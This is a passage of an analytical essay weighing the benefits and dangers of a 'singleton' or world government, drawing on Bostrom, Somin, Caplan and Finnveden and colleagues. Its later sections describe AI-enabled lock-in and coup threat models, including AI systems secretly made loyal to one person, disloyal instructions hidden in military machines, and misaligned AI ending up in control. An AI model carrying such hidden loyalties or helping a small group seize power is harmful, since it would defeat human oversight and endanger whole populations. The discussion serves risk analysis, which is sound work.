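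Suppose five states have equal chances of making a breakthrough that would let the winner take all 100 units of the world's resources. They could instead create an authority that would give each state 20. Each state would get 20 units on average either way, but extra units usually help less as a state gets richer. If the benefit of *r* units is √*r*, an equal share is worth √20, or about 4.5, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100 = 2. All five should therefore agree to share. But a selfish state that put its own chance of winning above about 45% would refuse, so agreement gets harder as a leader emerges.

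Bostrom admits that the winner of such a race might itself form a singleton, but he argues that a singleton created in advance could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is a reason to prefer one singleton to another, and it supports singletons in general much less than the arms-race example does.

### Evolution that nobody steers

Bostrom's fourth example, which he develops in *The Future of Human Evolution*, is the most ambitious. Evolution has produced conscious, intelligent beings so far, but he thinks this is weak evidence about what it will do next. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began before anyone evolved to wonder about it, those who did evolve would still look back on a long record of progress. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

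1. Agents whose lives are worth valuing may be less efficient than agents whose lives are not.
2. If so, the more efficient agents will gradually take over unless someone intervenes.
3. Trying to prevent such agents from arising will not work.
4. The only other remedy is to change which traits society rewards.
5. A power that does this alone will lose ground to powers that don't.
6. So only a singleton could do it.

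To support the first step, Bostrom imagines human minds that run on computers and can buy services from specialised mental modules. They outsource their arithmetic, then their use of language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Anyone who insists on doing these things personally can't compete. The result might be a rich society full of intelligent machinery, but with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, because humour, friendship and art no longer give anyone an advantage.

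Life today is not like this, but Bostrom thinks that may be temporary. Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up. Minds on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could outgrow the economy and push incomes down to subsistence. Bostrom argues that dancing and poetry might not last in such a world, even if they survive today because they advertise a person's health and wit. Minds that copy themselves may have no need to attract mates, and an auditor could certify their abilities more efficiently than a display could show them.

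Even a small growth advantage compounds. Suppose an efficient type makes up 1% of the population and grows 1% faster than everyone else in each period. After *t* periods, the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's is 1.01ᵗ/99. The efficient type reaches half the population when 1.01ᵗ = 99, after about 462 periods, and 99% after about 462 more.

A society might try to stop such types from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but new traits can also come from learning, enhancement or unexpected combinations of modules. To prevent all of these, it would have to ban experiments and stay the same forever. Bostrom adds that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

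Changing the rewards looks more promising. A tax that removed the efficient type's growth advantage would keep that type at 1% of the population. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban, because outsourcing can be very productive and even unconscious robots might enlarge the economy that supports everyone else. He doubts that a free market alone would protect worthwhile lives. Efficient agents might rob the others or lobby for unfair laws, and the others' values might drift over time. The survival of worthwhile lives is also a public good, which everyone may want but would rather have others provide.

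The tax has to apply almost everywhere. If half the world adopts it and the efficient type is evenly spread, the untaxed agents of that type start as 0.5% of the world's population and become a majority after about 532 periods, only 70 later than with no tax. If 99% of the world adopts it, they become a majority after about 926 periods. Partial coverage only delays this outcome, unless the taxed regions can stop the others from expanding. This is why Bostrom thinks control of evolution requires a singleton. Hanson (2003) similarly wrote that nobody could take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe.

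A singleton could equally tax leisure and subsidise drudgery, which would speed up the process Bostrom fears. He also says we have no strong reason to believe that evolution is heading towards either of his two futures, or to rule it out. His argument is therefore better evidence about what the remedy would require than about whether anyone will need it.

### Value erosion

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be a past example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Farming therefore spread without anyone deciding that humanity should take it up. Assadi uses Allan Dafoe's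 term "value erosion" for the case in which competition permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become.

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government. Another is coordination among independent powers that is strong enough to stop them from doing what competition rewards. The third is a defensive advantage so large that a society can safely ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least:

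P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts each of the three factors at 50% must accept a probability of at least 12.5%. For the product to fall below 1% with equal factors, each would have to be below about 22%. Assadi wants to show how confident someone must be about the distant future to dismiss the possibility.

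An evolutionary future is probably not inevitable, even without these conditions. Assadi mentions common practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Technology currently changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate such practices before circumstances change again. That protection might disappear if technological progress slowed or stopped.

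An evolutionary future need not be bad, since much of what is good today came from processes that nobody planned. Competition causes value erosion only if it favours things much worse than what people would otherwise have chosen. A world government could try to prevent this, but it would need to understand the long-run effects of its policies, and it would have to last. Assadi points out that a world government that ruled for a million years and then split into rival states would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time left for life on Earth.

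### A vulnerable world

A new technology could do damage much faster than evolution. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that making a nuclear bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept this secret for long, because other scientists would have discovered it independently, and sooner or later somebody would have bombed a city.

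According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Many people also act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

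He sees two ways to make such a world safe: extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Some dangers would require only one, and others would require both. The case for global governance is clearest when a weapon made in one country could kill people everywhere, as an engineered plague might. If each of 200 states independently had a 99% chance of stopping every such attack from its territory in a given year, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A world authority could bring the weakest police forces up to the standard of the best, but each force would need a success rate far above 99%, which would probably require watching people very closely.

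Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson replies in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes Sandberg, who reported in 2018 that he had found no strong trend of this kind. By Sandberg's measure, nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is reasonable evidence that the danger had not been growing steadily up to 2018, but it is much weaker evidence about a single future discovery and can't cover anything invented since.

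Hanson also worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, because it is hard to weigh those that favour more governance against those that favour less. This objection seems stronger, since Bostrom acknowledges that he barely discusses the possible downsides of global governance in his paper, including tyranny.

### What treaties can do

Independent powers have solved some serious coordination problems without a singleton. States agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. On a much smaller scale, Assadi describes a system that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied among fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by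 lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They watched one another and needed no outside authority to enforce the rules.

Cheating was easy to see in Alanya, and no country could conquer its neighbours by continuing to use CFCs. Other problems are harder to solve by agreement. In the arms-race example, a treaty can last because a state that cheats will suffer in later rounds. But if one secret breach gives a state a decisive strategic advantage, the others may be unable to punish it later. Treaties are also poorly suited to controlling evolution, because a small region that stays outside can eventually undo what the rest have achieved.

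Better technology might make treaties more reliable. Assadi explains that states sometimes fight because they can't prove how strong they are without revealing military secrets, and sometimes because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of fighting, but the stronger state might later use its larger share to demand more. Requiring each state to deposit money that it loses if it breaks the agreement might prevent this. In the arms-race example, a deposit of 2 would have the same effect as a fine of 2, provided that neither state could seize it back.

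Another idea is for rivals to build machines together that would enforce their treaties. Each side would then have to trust a machine that the other had helped to design. A 2015 programming contest shows why that is difficult. Entrants had to write innocent-looking software for checking nuclear warheads before a state dismantled them. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could have got credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its weapons.

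A treaty system becomes more like a singleton as its enforcement becomes more reliable. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). A global treaty system that its members could neither leave nor defeat might resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. Treaties are therefore an alternative to a singleton where fairly loose enforcement is enough, but for the hardest problems the choice may be between different kinds of singleton.

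### War inside one state

Abolishing independent states would end war between states by definition, but it wouldn't remove people's reasons to fight. Provinces could still fight a civil war over a river. A singleton could defeat any revolt against itself, but it might still tolerate local wars or kill large numbers of its own people. A world government too weak to be a singleton could lose control.

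Suppose the risk of a catastrophic war between states is 0.5% a year. If a world government cut this to 0.1% but added a 0.3% risk of an equally deadly civil war, the total risk would fall only to 0.4%. These figures are invented, but they show that we would overstate the benefit of a world government if we ignored the new conflicts it could cause. Creating the government could also start a war. Bostrom warns that this is a particular danger if one group tries to form a singleton by force while others are still powerful, though he adds that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous too.

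### What strong defences can do

If defence became much easier than attack, societies might not need to coordinate in order to live as they liked. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders as a possible precedent. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the major continents, but distance protected some islanders until ships could reach them. Space might offer similar protection, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Sandberg gives another reason to expect strong defences. Settlers could destroy their resources rather than let an invader have them, so an invasion would not be worthwhile.

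Safe borders would still leave some of Bostrom's problems unsolved. He distinguishes between a way of life that dies out and one that survives with a shrinking share of the world's resources. Strong defences might keep a way of life from dying out, but its share could still shrink, because unclaimed stars would go to whoever expanded fastest. Defences also wouldn't protect a society from a plague made by one of its own citizens, or from evolution within its borders. The society would have to control these dangers itself, and if outsiders couldn't reach it at all, it might have to be a small singleton to do so.

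Assadi leaves open whether distant-future technology will favour attack or defence. If it strongly favours defence, the case for a single authority over everyone becomes much weaker, and such an authority would also be harder to create.

### How large the gains would be

The value of a singleton's coordination depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. If a disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and its probability is *p* in a divided world and *q* under a singleton, the singleton's net benefit is (*p* − *q*) × *L* minus the cost of running it. Suppose that *L* is 100, the running cost is 5, and the singleton cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, which leaves the world 15 better off. If treaties and better defences could have cut the risk to 12%, the singleton removes only 2 more percentage points and leaves the world 3 worse off than it would have been with those measures alone. The fair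 comparison is with a divided world that has made good use of its other options.

A singleton is likely to bring large gains only if serious dangers remain after states have done what they can separately and by agreement. Such dangers are most plausible where a single breach could be decisive, where cheating is hard to detect, or where a few outsiders could undo everyone else's efforts. The singleton must also know how to deal with the danger and survive long enough to do it. If it has the wrong aims, *q* may be higher than *p*.

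These conditions could hold at some times and not at others. Nuclear arms races have already happened, but nobody has yet colonised another star or copied a human mind onto a computer. Someone could accept Bostrom's argument about evolution and still think it far too early to create a singleton. Bostrom says that even if only a singleton could eventually prevent the worst outcomes, which policies make sense now is a separate question.

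## What is lost when no outside power remains

Some critics fear even a singleton that starts with excellent aims, because no independent power would be left to help if it later went wrong. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. He writes that states can turn bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad".

This objection counts against singletons in general, but someone who raises it can still accept the neutrality claim. They need only think that supremacy removes protections people have in a divided world, not that it is bad in itself.

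### How other states limit a bad one

An outside check is a pressure from beyond a state's borders that limits how bad the state can become or how long it stays bad. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, Bostrom says that any of these things might happen:

- Other states overtake it.
- Other states invade it or intervene in its affairs.
- Some of its people emigrate.
- Technology and scientific ideas from abroad gradually reach it.
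- Its people see that other societies are doing better, and this inspires a reform or a revolution.

A bad singleton would face no outside checks. How much that matters depends partly on how well such checks work today, and their record is mixed. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in the four years before Vietnam drove them out, according to an article on long-lasting tyranny by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. North Korea's Kim dynasty had been in power for 76 years when the article appeared, despite having a much richer and freer neighbour. So an outside check can end a terrible government too late to prevent most of the harm, or fail to end it for generations.

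Outside pressure can also undo good policies. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in*, 2023), but it took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A peaceful singleton would face no such foreign threat. Outside checks push states towards whatever makes them strong, rich or attractive to live in, so they favour good government only to the extent that bad government makes a state weak or poor, or drives its people away.

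### Voting with one's feet

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the law professor Ilya Somin opposes world government because nobody could emigrate from it. He also considers nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world, and he supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders.

Somin thinks that "foot voting", or moving to a place with a better government, is in important ways a better method of political choice than voting in elections. One vote almost never changes an election result, so most people have little reason to study the issues. A family that moves to another country gets a different government, so it has a good reason to find out what that government is like. Somin expects voters to be even less informed in a world democracy, because they would have to understand the problems of places they know almost nothing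 about. A world government would therefore make elections work worse and leave people no outside government to move to.

He also thinks that rivalry between states improves governments. States compete for businesses, investment and productive workers, which limits how heavily they can tax and regulate. Those that find better policies can get ahead, as Britain did in the nineteenth century. He gives the example of a 15% minimum tax on multinational firms, proposed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Somin thinks the tax would destroy more wealth than it raised, and that a world government could impose it, or a heavier one, on everyone. A supporter could reply that states face a coordination problem, since each cuts its rate to attract firms from the others until all of them collect less than they want. Whether this competition does more good than harm depends on what governments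 would do with the extra money.

Somin's point about examples doesn't depend on any view of taxation. He thinks the example of the West played an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that the move to democracy in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire similar changes in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. A world government could study history, but it would have no other existing government to compare itself with.

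Somin admits that a world government might increase foot voting by removing the barriers between countries. This is a large concession, because those barriers stop many people from moving today. A world republic with open borders between a thousand provinces might give most people more choice than they have now. Somin replies that many governments allow or even enforce barriers to movement within their own territory, and that states could admit more migrants without a world government. He could add that people can't escape a policy by moving to another province if it applies in all of them. The people who most need to emigrate are often those their government is persecuting, and a singleton could continue to persecute them wherever they moved.

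### Ten states and one singleton

A simple model shows when outside checks matter most. Suppose ten states of equal size each have an independent 10% chance of turning bad, and a singleton ruling the same territory would also have a 10% chance. The table gives the average share of the world that would end up bad under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Ten states | One singleton |
|---|---|---|
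| No outside checks | 10% | 10% |
| Outside checks rescue 80% of bad states | 2% | 10% |
| The same checks, but half the risk comes from a cause that turns all ten states bad at once | 6% | 10% |
| No outside checks, and any bad state ruins the whole world | 65% | 10% |
| Outside checks stop 80% of bad states before they can ruin the whole world | 18% | 10% |

In the first row, the averages are equal because every part of the world has the same chance of a bad government either way. But the chance that all ten states turn bad is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, while the singleton has a 10% chance of turning bad everywhere. However, the divided world has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having no bad government at all, compared with 90% for the singleton.

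Someone who cares only about the average number of people under bad governments has no reason to prefer either arrangement in the first row. But if a disaster might be permanent, there is a good reason to prefer ten states. People in the surviving states could resettle the ruined ones or preserve what the others had lost, but if everything fails together, nobody is left to do this.

The second row gives the central point of Bostrom's objection. If other states rescue 80% of bad states, 2% of the world stays bad on average, but nobody can rescue a bad singleton. This result depends entirely on how often rescue succeeds, and the examples of Cambodia and North Korea suggest that 80% may be too high.

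States don't turn bad independently either. As Somin says, fascist and communist movements exploited crises in the early twentieth century to seize power in several countries. In the third row, half of each state's risk comes from a crisis that would leave no healthy state to rescue the others. Outside checks then reduce the average only to 6%.

The comparison reverses in the last two rows, where a single bad state can ruin the whole world, for example by releasing an engineered plague. More states then mean more chances of ruin. With no checks, the chance that at least one of the ten turns bad is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If outside checks stop 80% of bad states in time, each state has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the total risk is about 18%. The checks would have to stop about 90% of bad states to bring the total down to the singleton's 10%. These figures leave out wars that ten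 decent states might blunder into.

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reaches the opposite conclusion, that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk even if Bostrom's urn contains a black ball. The model can produce this result if outside checks nearly always work in time, or if a singleton is much more likely than a typical state to turn bad.

There is some reason to think it would be. Somin argues that people with little experience of democracy would make up most of a world government's population, and that the world's average political development today is closer to Germany's in 1933 than to modern Western Europe's. But Deudney's point about foreign threats also applies, since a world government could not use them to justify repression. The founders of a singleton might also take unusual care, because they would know how much depended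 on getting it right. The assumption that both risks are 10% is therefore only a convenient starting point.

The table also leaves out how risk builds up over time. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Its risk of becoming one within a century is about 63%, since its chance of staying democratic is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Somin mistakenly gives 37% as the risk, so the correct figure makes his argument stronger.

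An independent country with the same annual risk could fall to a dictator and recover, perhaps several times. If a good government turns bad with probability *a* each year, and a bad one recovers with probability *r*, then in the long run the government is bad a fraction *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the time. When *a* is 1% and *r* is 10%, this is about 9%. If *r* falls to 0.1%, it is about 91%, and if recovery is impossible, the government will almost certainly turn bad eventually and stay that way. The main effect of losing outside checks may therefore be to make bad governments last longer, rather than to make them arise more often.

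### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian government could rule the whole world and last. By his count, over 100 million civilians died in the twentieth century under governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China. He wrote that the rulers needed only a small part of this brutality to keep power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers.

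These regimes were fairly short-lived. In extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people under Stalin's successors, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume relatively normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy.

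Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. To last, he argues, a regime needs future leaders who still believe in it. If they see that people in freer countries live better, they may lose their faith, but if the regime shuts out foreign influence completely, it may fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its future leaders would have no freer countries to compare it with.

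We can't infer from history how long such a government would last, because the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes all had powerful rivals. The historical record fits Caplan's explanation, but so few regimes of this kind have existed that many other explanations would fit as well.

Some evidence also suggests that succession matters less than Caplan believes. Finnveden and colleagues report a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators presumably lose power for other reasons first. But Stalin and Mao were not average dictators, and both held power until they died. Ageing might matter most for rulers who have already defeated their rivals.

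Caplan sees danger in any technology that would help a regime solve the problem of succession. In a passage he reprints in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he suggests that a regime could use genetic tests to keep people with a tendency towards critical thinking out of the ruling party. A more ambitious regime could take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens. He thinks this would soon make it extremely unlikely that a secret sceptic could rise to the top. That seems too confident. Genes may significantly influence people's politics, as he says, but experience does too, and children of loyal parents can still become disillusioned.

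Caplan estimates in his chapter, and repeats in a later Econlib post, a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He calls this probability unconditional, meaning that he bases it on everything he knows and doesn't assume that a world government will form. He admits that it involves a good deal of guesswork.

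Someone deciding whether to create a world government needs to know how likely lasting totalitarianism is if one is created. Caplan's 5% must equal the chance that a world government forms in the next thousand years, multiplied by the chance that it then becomes totalitarian within that time and lasts. If the chance that one forms is 50%, his estimate implies that a world government has a 10% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If the chance that one forms is only 20%, the figure rises to 25%. His estimate is therefore more alarming for people who think that a world government is unlikely to form unless someone sets out to create one.

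80,000 Hours puts the chance of "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever, at below 1% over roughly the next century. Caplan's estimate of 5% over ten centuries is similar, since it works out to about 0.5% a century if the risk is constant. The two aren't fully comparable, because 80,000 Hours also counts regimes that dominate only a large part of the world. In its calculation, a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself permanently has a 5% chance of success. This figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If a dictator took over an existing singleton, no outside power would be left to resist, so 5% would probably be too low.

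Caplan concludes that people who want the world to unite against catastrophes should consider whether unification is the greater threat. He says history shows the value of moderation and inaction, since many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while many that waged "total war" on it starved. This is weak evidence about dangers like an engineered plague, which would not go away gradually. His conclusion also depends on his view that most catastrophic dangers are small. After reading the whole book in which his chapter appeared, including its essays on asteroids, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, he wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause. But nuclear war is also one of the dangers that a world authority would be most useful against.

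### Institutions that would not age

Caplan was thinking mainly about human rulers, who grow old and depend on other people. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do those people's work. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Lock-in occurs when institutions or values become so stable that later people cannot change them. The paper argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

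Such an institution would first have to remember its goals accurately. Written records are a poor way to do this. We can read the Bible, for example, but we can't ask its writers what they would have thought about a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that had learned its founders' views in great detail, and consult those minds whenever a new case arose.

The institution could protect these minds from damage by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that disagreed with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point in the record, the chance that most copies are wrong there is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The method fails if one event damages all the copies, as a meteor might if they were in the same building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

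Its AI systems would also have to carry out the stored goals faithfully. Today's governments rely on officials and soldiers who have their own interests, and many coups succeed because the people meant to protect a ruler turn against him or stand aside. An institution run by AGI systems would not depend on human loyalty. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that researchers could solve this problem with enough time and effort. If they don't, and companies keep building more powerful AI, systems with goals nobody chose could end up ruling the world.

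Even an AI that began with the right goals might change them as it learned. In humans, values are mixed up with habits, intuitions and experiences, and the same might be true of an AI. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever it made an important decision, and give this copy only the information it needed. It could also present the information to several copies in different ways and let them debate. The most extreme precaution would be to ban any reasoning that might change the institution's values, which could end progress in philosophy or even in technology.

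The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. If it already dominated the world economy, it could build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber everyone else and watch people as closely as necessary. It might need to watch only for weapons of mass destruction, rival organisations of similar strength, and anyone trying to leave its territory and settle in space. Stopping those settlers would close the only route by which a new outside power could arise.

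Together, these methods could remove all the usual causes of a tyranny's fall, which 80,000 Hours lists as foreign competition, resistance at home and the death of the ruler. An AI could carry out a dictator's wishes long after he died. But the same article says that new technology might also help people share information and organise resistance.

These claims are about what is possible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by never changing. Setting aside the danger of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that stability is possible even for a trillion years. They admit they cannot rule out every way an institution's values might drift. Their confidence rests on reasoning rather than experience, since no government or machine has come close to lasting a million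 years.

Lock-in could happen in stages. Rulers might first make their institutions secure for a few decades, then use that time to make them secure for centuries, and so on. They wouldn't need all the technology at the start, or even a clear idea of what they wanted to preserve. People might not notice when change became impossible, because each step could look like an ordinary measure against terrorism or civil war.

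### Diversity as a safeguard

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by maintaining a variety of societies within it. Provinces could then do much of what states now do for one another. They could compete, take in one another's emigrants and copy one another's successes, and the central authority could intervene if one became a tyranny.

This would work well against a bad province but not against a bad centre. Suppose a singleton has ten provinces, each with a 10% chance of turning bad, and the others rescue 80% of those that do. Suppose also that the centre has a 10% chance of turning bad, and that every province would turn bad with it. The average share of the world that ends up bad is then 10% + 90% × 2%, or 11.8%. Diversity cuts the risk from the provinces themselves from 10% to 2%, but the centre accounts for 10 of the 11.8 percentage points.

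To protect themselves against the centre, the provinces would need some power over it. Like the citizens of the world republic, they could control it together without ending the singleton, for instance through a council that could appoint and dismiss its officials. To reduce the centre's risk from 10% to 2%, these inside checks would have to stop 80% of attempts to misuse its power, the same share that the outside checks stopped in the model.

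Somin has only moderate hopes for such arrangements. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government's power has tended to grow over time, especially in crises. He also complains of "fair weather federalism", in which politicians defend the rights of the provinces only when this suits their party. But he accepts that federal constitutions have often kept governments less centralised than they would otherwise have been. None of the three countries he names has become a dictatorship, so the growth of central power is not the same as its abuse.

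Two commenters on Caplan's 2005 post disagreed about whether inside checks would survive without outside ones. One objected that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The other answered that a carefully planned world constitution could at least hamper a would-be despot by balancing power among several institutions, and also made Deudney's point about foreign enemies. The worry about having nowhere else to go still has some force, because a government that mistreats its doctors and engineers today may lose them to other countries, whatever its constitution permits. In a singleton, the courts and the council would have to provide all the protection.

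Provinces also cannot show what a better government at the highest level would look like. They can see when one of them has a better school system, but if the singleton is badly designed, nobody can compare it with a similar world that has a different design. People could still try to learn from history or theory, as long as the singleton did not control what they read.

### Locking in something good

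Stability would protect good institutions as well as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues mention that people might want to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. A singleton that kept slavery and torture from returning for a million years would do enormous good.

As a rough comparison, the earlier formula implies that states which turn bad with a probability of 1% a year and recover with a probability of 10% a year are bad about 9% of the time. A permanent singleton with a 10% chance of being bad from the start would be bad for almost the same share of the time on average, but its outcome is decided only once. If its founders could reduce that chance to 1%, it would do much better on average than the states, even though nobody could correct it afterwards.

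The founders would have to judge for themselves whether they had reduced the risk, and people have often been confident in institutions that their descendants found appalling. Many respectable people in 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery, and if they could have locked in the best society they could imagine, slavery might still exist. We may have similar blind spots. Outside checks would not necessarily reveal them, since a reformer in 1700 who looked abroad would have found slavery in many other countries too. But change remained possible, and people eventually abolished slavery.

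A more promising idea is to make only the method of change permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that people could change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Later generations could then correct their ancestors' moral mistakes, and nobody could seize power and stop them. But somebody would have to define the approved processes at the start, including who could vote and what counted as reflection rather than manipulation. A mistake in those definitions might be very hard to correct, because the institution would treat any attempt to change them outside the approved processes as an attack.

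Keeping the world divided can also be irreversible. If many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, coordinating them might become permanently impossible, which Finnveden and colleagues also count as a form of lock-in. People who postpone a singleton may therefore not be able to create one later if they find they need it.

### Whether large powers always decay

Some people doubt that a singleton would last. Rome, the Mongol Khanate, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire each dominated a large part of the world its people knew, and all of them fell. The British Empire was very inventive at its height and helped to produce the Industrial Revolution, but later stagnated and broke up, and its former parts went on competing with one another. A singleton might have the same fate. Even without rivals, it would have to deal with errors, unexpected events and internal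 politics, perhaps across many light years. If it failed to become more intelligent and capable, it would fall apart, and its pieces would compete again.

But the empires in this argument were not singletons. The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded it, and the others had foreign enemies too. Their history is good evidence that powers with rivals eventually fall, but much weaker evidence about a power without any. One commenter on Caplan's post suggested that ancient Egypt lasted so long because it faced little outside pressure to change. Egypt did have foreign enemies and was hardly totalitarian, but the example suggests that isolation can greatly slow decay.

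Stagnation is also less dangerous for a singleton than for an empire. An empire that stops improving may lose to a rival that doesn't, but a singleton has no rivals. Its mistakes could still leave it vulnerable to physical dangers. Finnveden and colleagues think that natural disasters large enough to threaten a civilisation are rare, and that they would do most of their damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years. A well-prepared AI civilisation could survive this by using other sources of energy. It might last without further progress until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, billions of years from now. A singleton spread over many stars would be harder to hold together, so the argument from decay is stronger there.

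Even if decay were certain, it might be very slow. A tyranny with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year would last a thousand years on average. Its collapse might also begin with a civil war in which all sides had the regime's weapons.

Good singletons would decay too. If they fell apart after a few centuries, arms races and unplanned evolution would start again, and most of the long-term benefits would disappear. People who want those benefits but count on decay to save them from a tyranny must therefore expect bad singletons to decay faster than good ones. Among today's states, the badly governed ones may decay faster because they tend to fall behind their neighbours and lose their most talented people to them, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours.

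## Who controls a singleton and how it comes to power

The inhabitants of a singleton have to live with whoever runs it for as long as it lasts. Someone might argue that its value depends entirely on who that is and how they came to power. On this view, we can't say in general whether a singleton is good or bad, just as we can't say whether it is good for a stranger to inherit a fortune without knowing more about the stranger.

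Controllers of a singleton can differ in their aims, ability and accountability. Suppose a plague breaks out in one province. Controllers with good aims would want to save the people there, and able ones would know whether closing the province's borders would help. Accountable ones could lose their positions if they closed the borders and let everyone inside starve. Kind but incompetent controllers might choose the wrong quarantine. The danger Hanson saw in a well-run world government was competence combined with bad aims. Accountability can improve both aims and ability over time, because people can dismiss a controller who is cruel or incompetent. But it only helps those who have a say. If the other provinces could vote and the infected one couldn't, a government fully accountable to its voters might still abandon the infected province.

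### Five kinds of controller

A single ruler could act quickly and wouldn't have to negotiate with anyone about the singleton's aims. But those aims would be whatever the ruler happened to want, and nobody could remove the ruler. With advanced AI, the ruler might not need loyal soldiers and officials. *How to make the future better* warns that the AI systems doing the work of a whole economy could in principle all answer to one person.

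Advanced AI might let a very small group seize power, the subject of *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A president could replace soldiers with machines that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself before selling them to an army. A few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan everyone else. Each of these plots would need far fewer willing helpers than a coup does today.

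*How to make the future better* suggests limiting uses of AI that could assist a coup and buying military AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of hiding a disloyal instruction in its machines. Buying from three suppliers instead of one lowers the chance that all of an army's machines are disloyal from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least some are disloyal from 10% to about 27%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal machines could defeat the disloyal ones.

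A company's board and shareholders can dismiss its chief executive. Forethought, the research organisation that published the note on AGI and world government, doubts that they could restrain a chief executive with superhuman AI, who might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them all. Corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested for it. Even if it worked, the largest shareholders would have the final say, and they are probably a small part of society.

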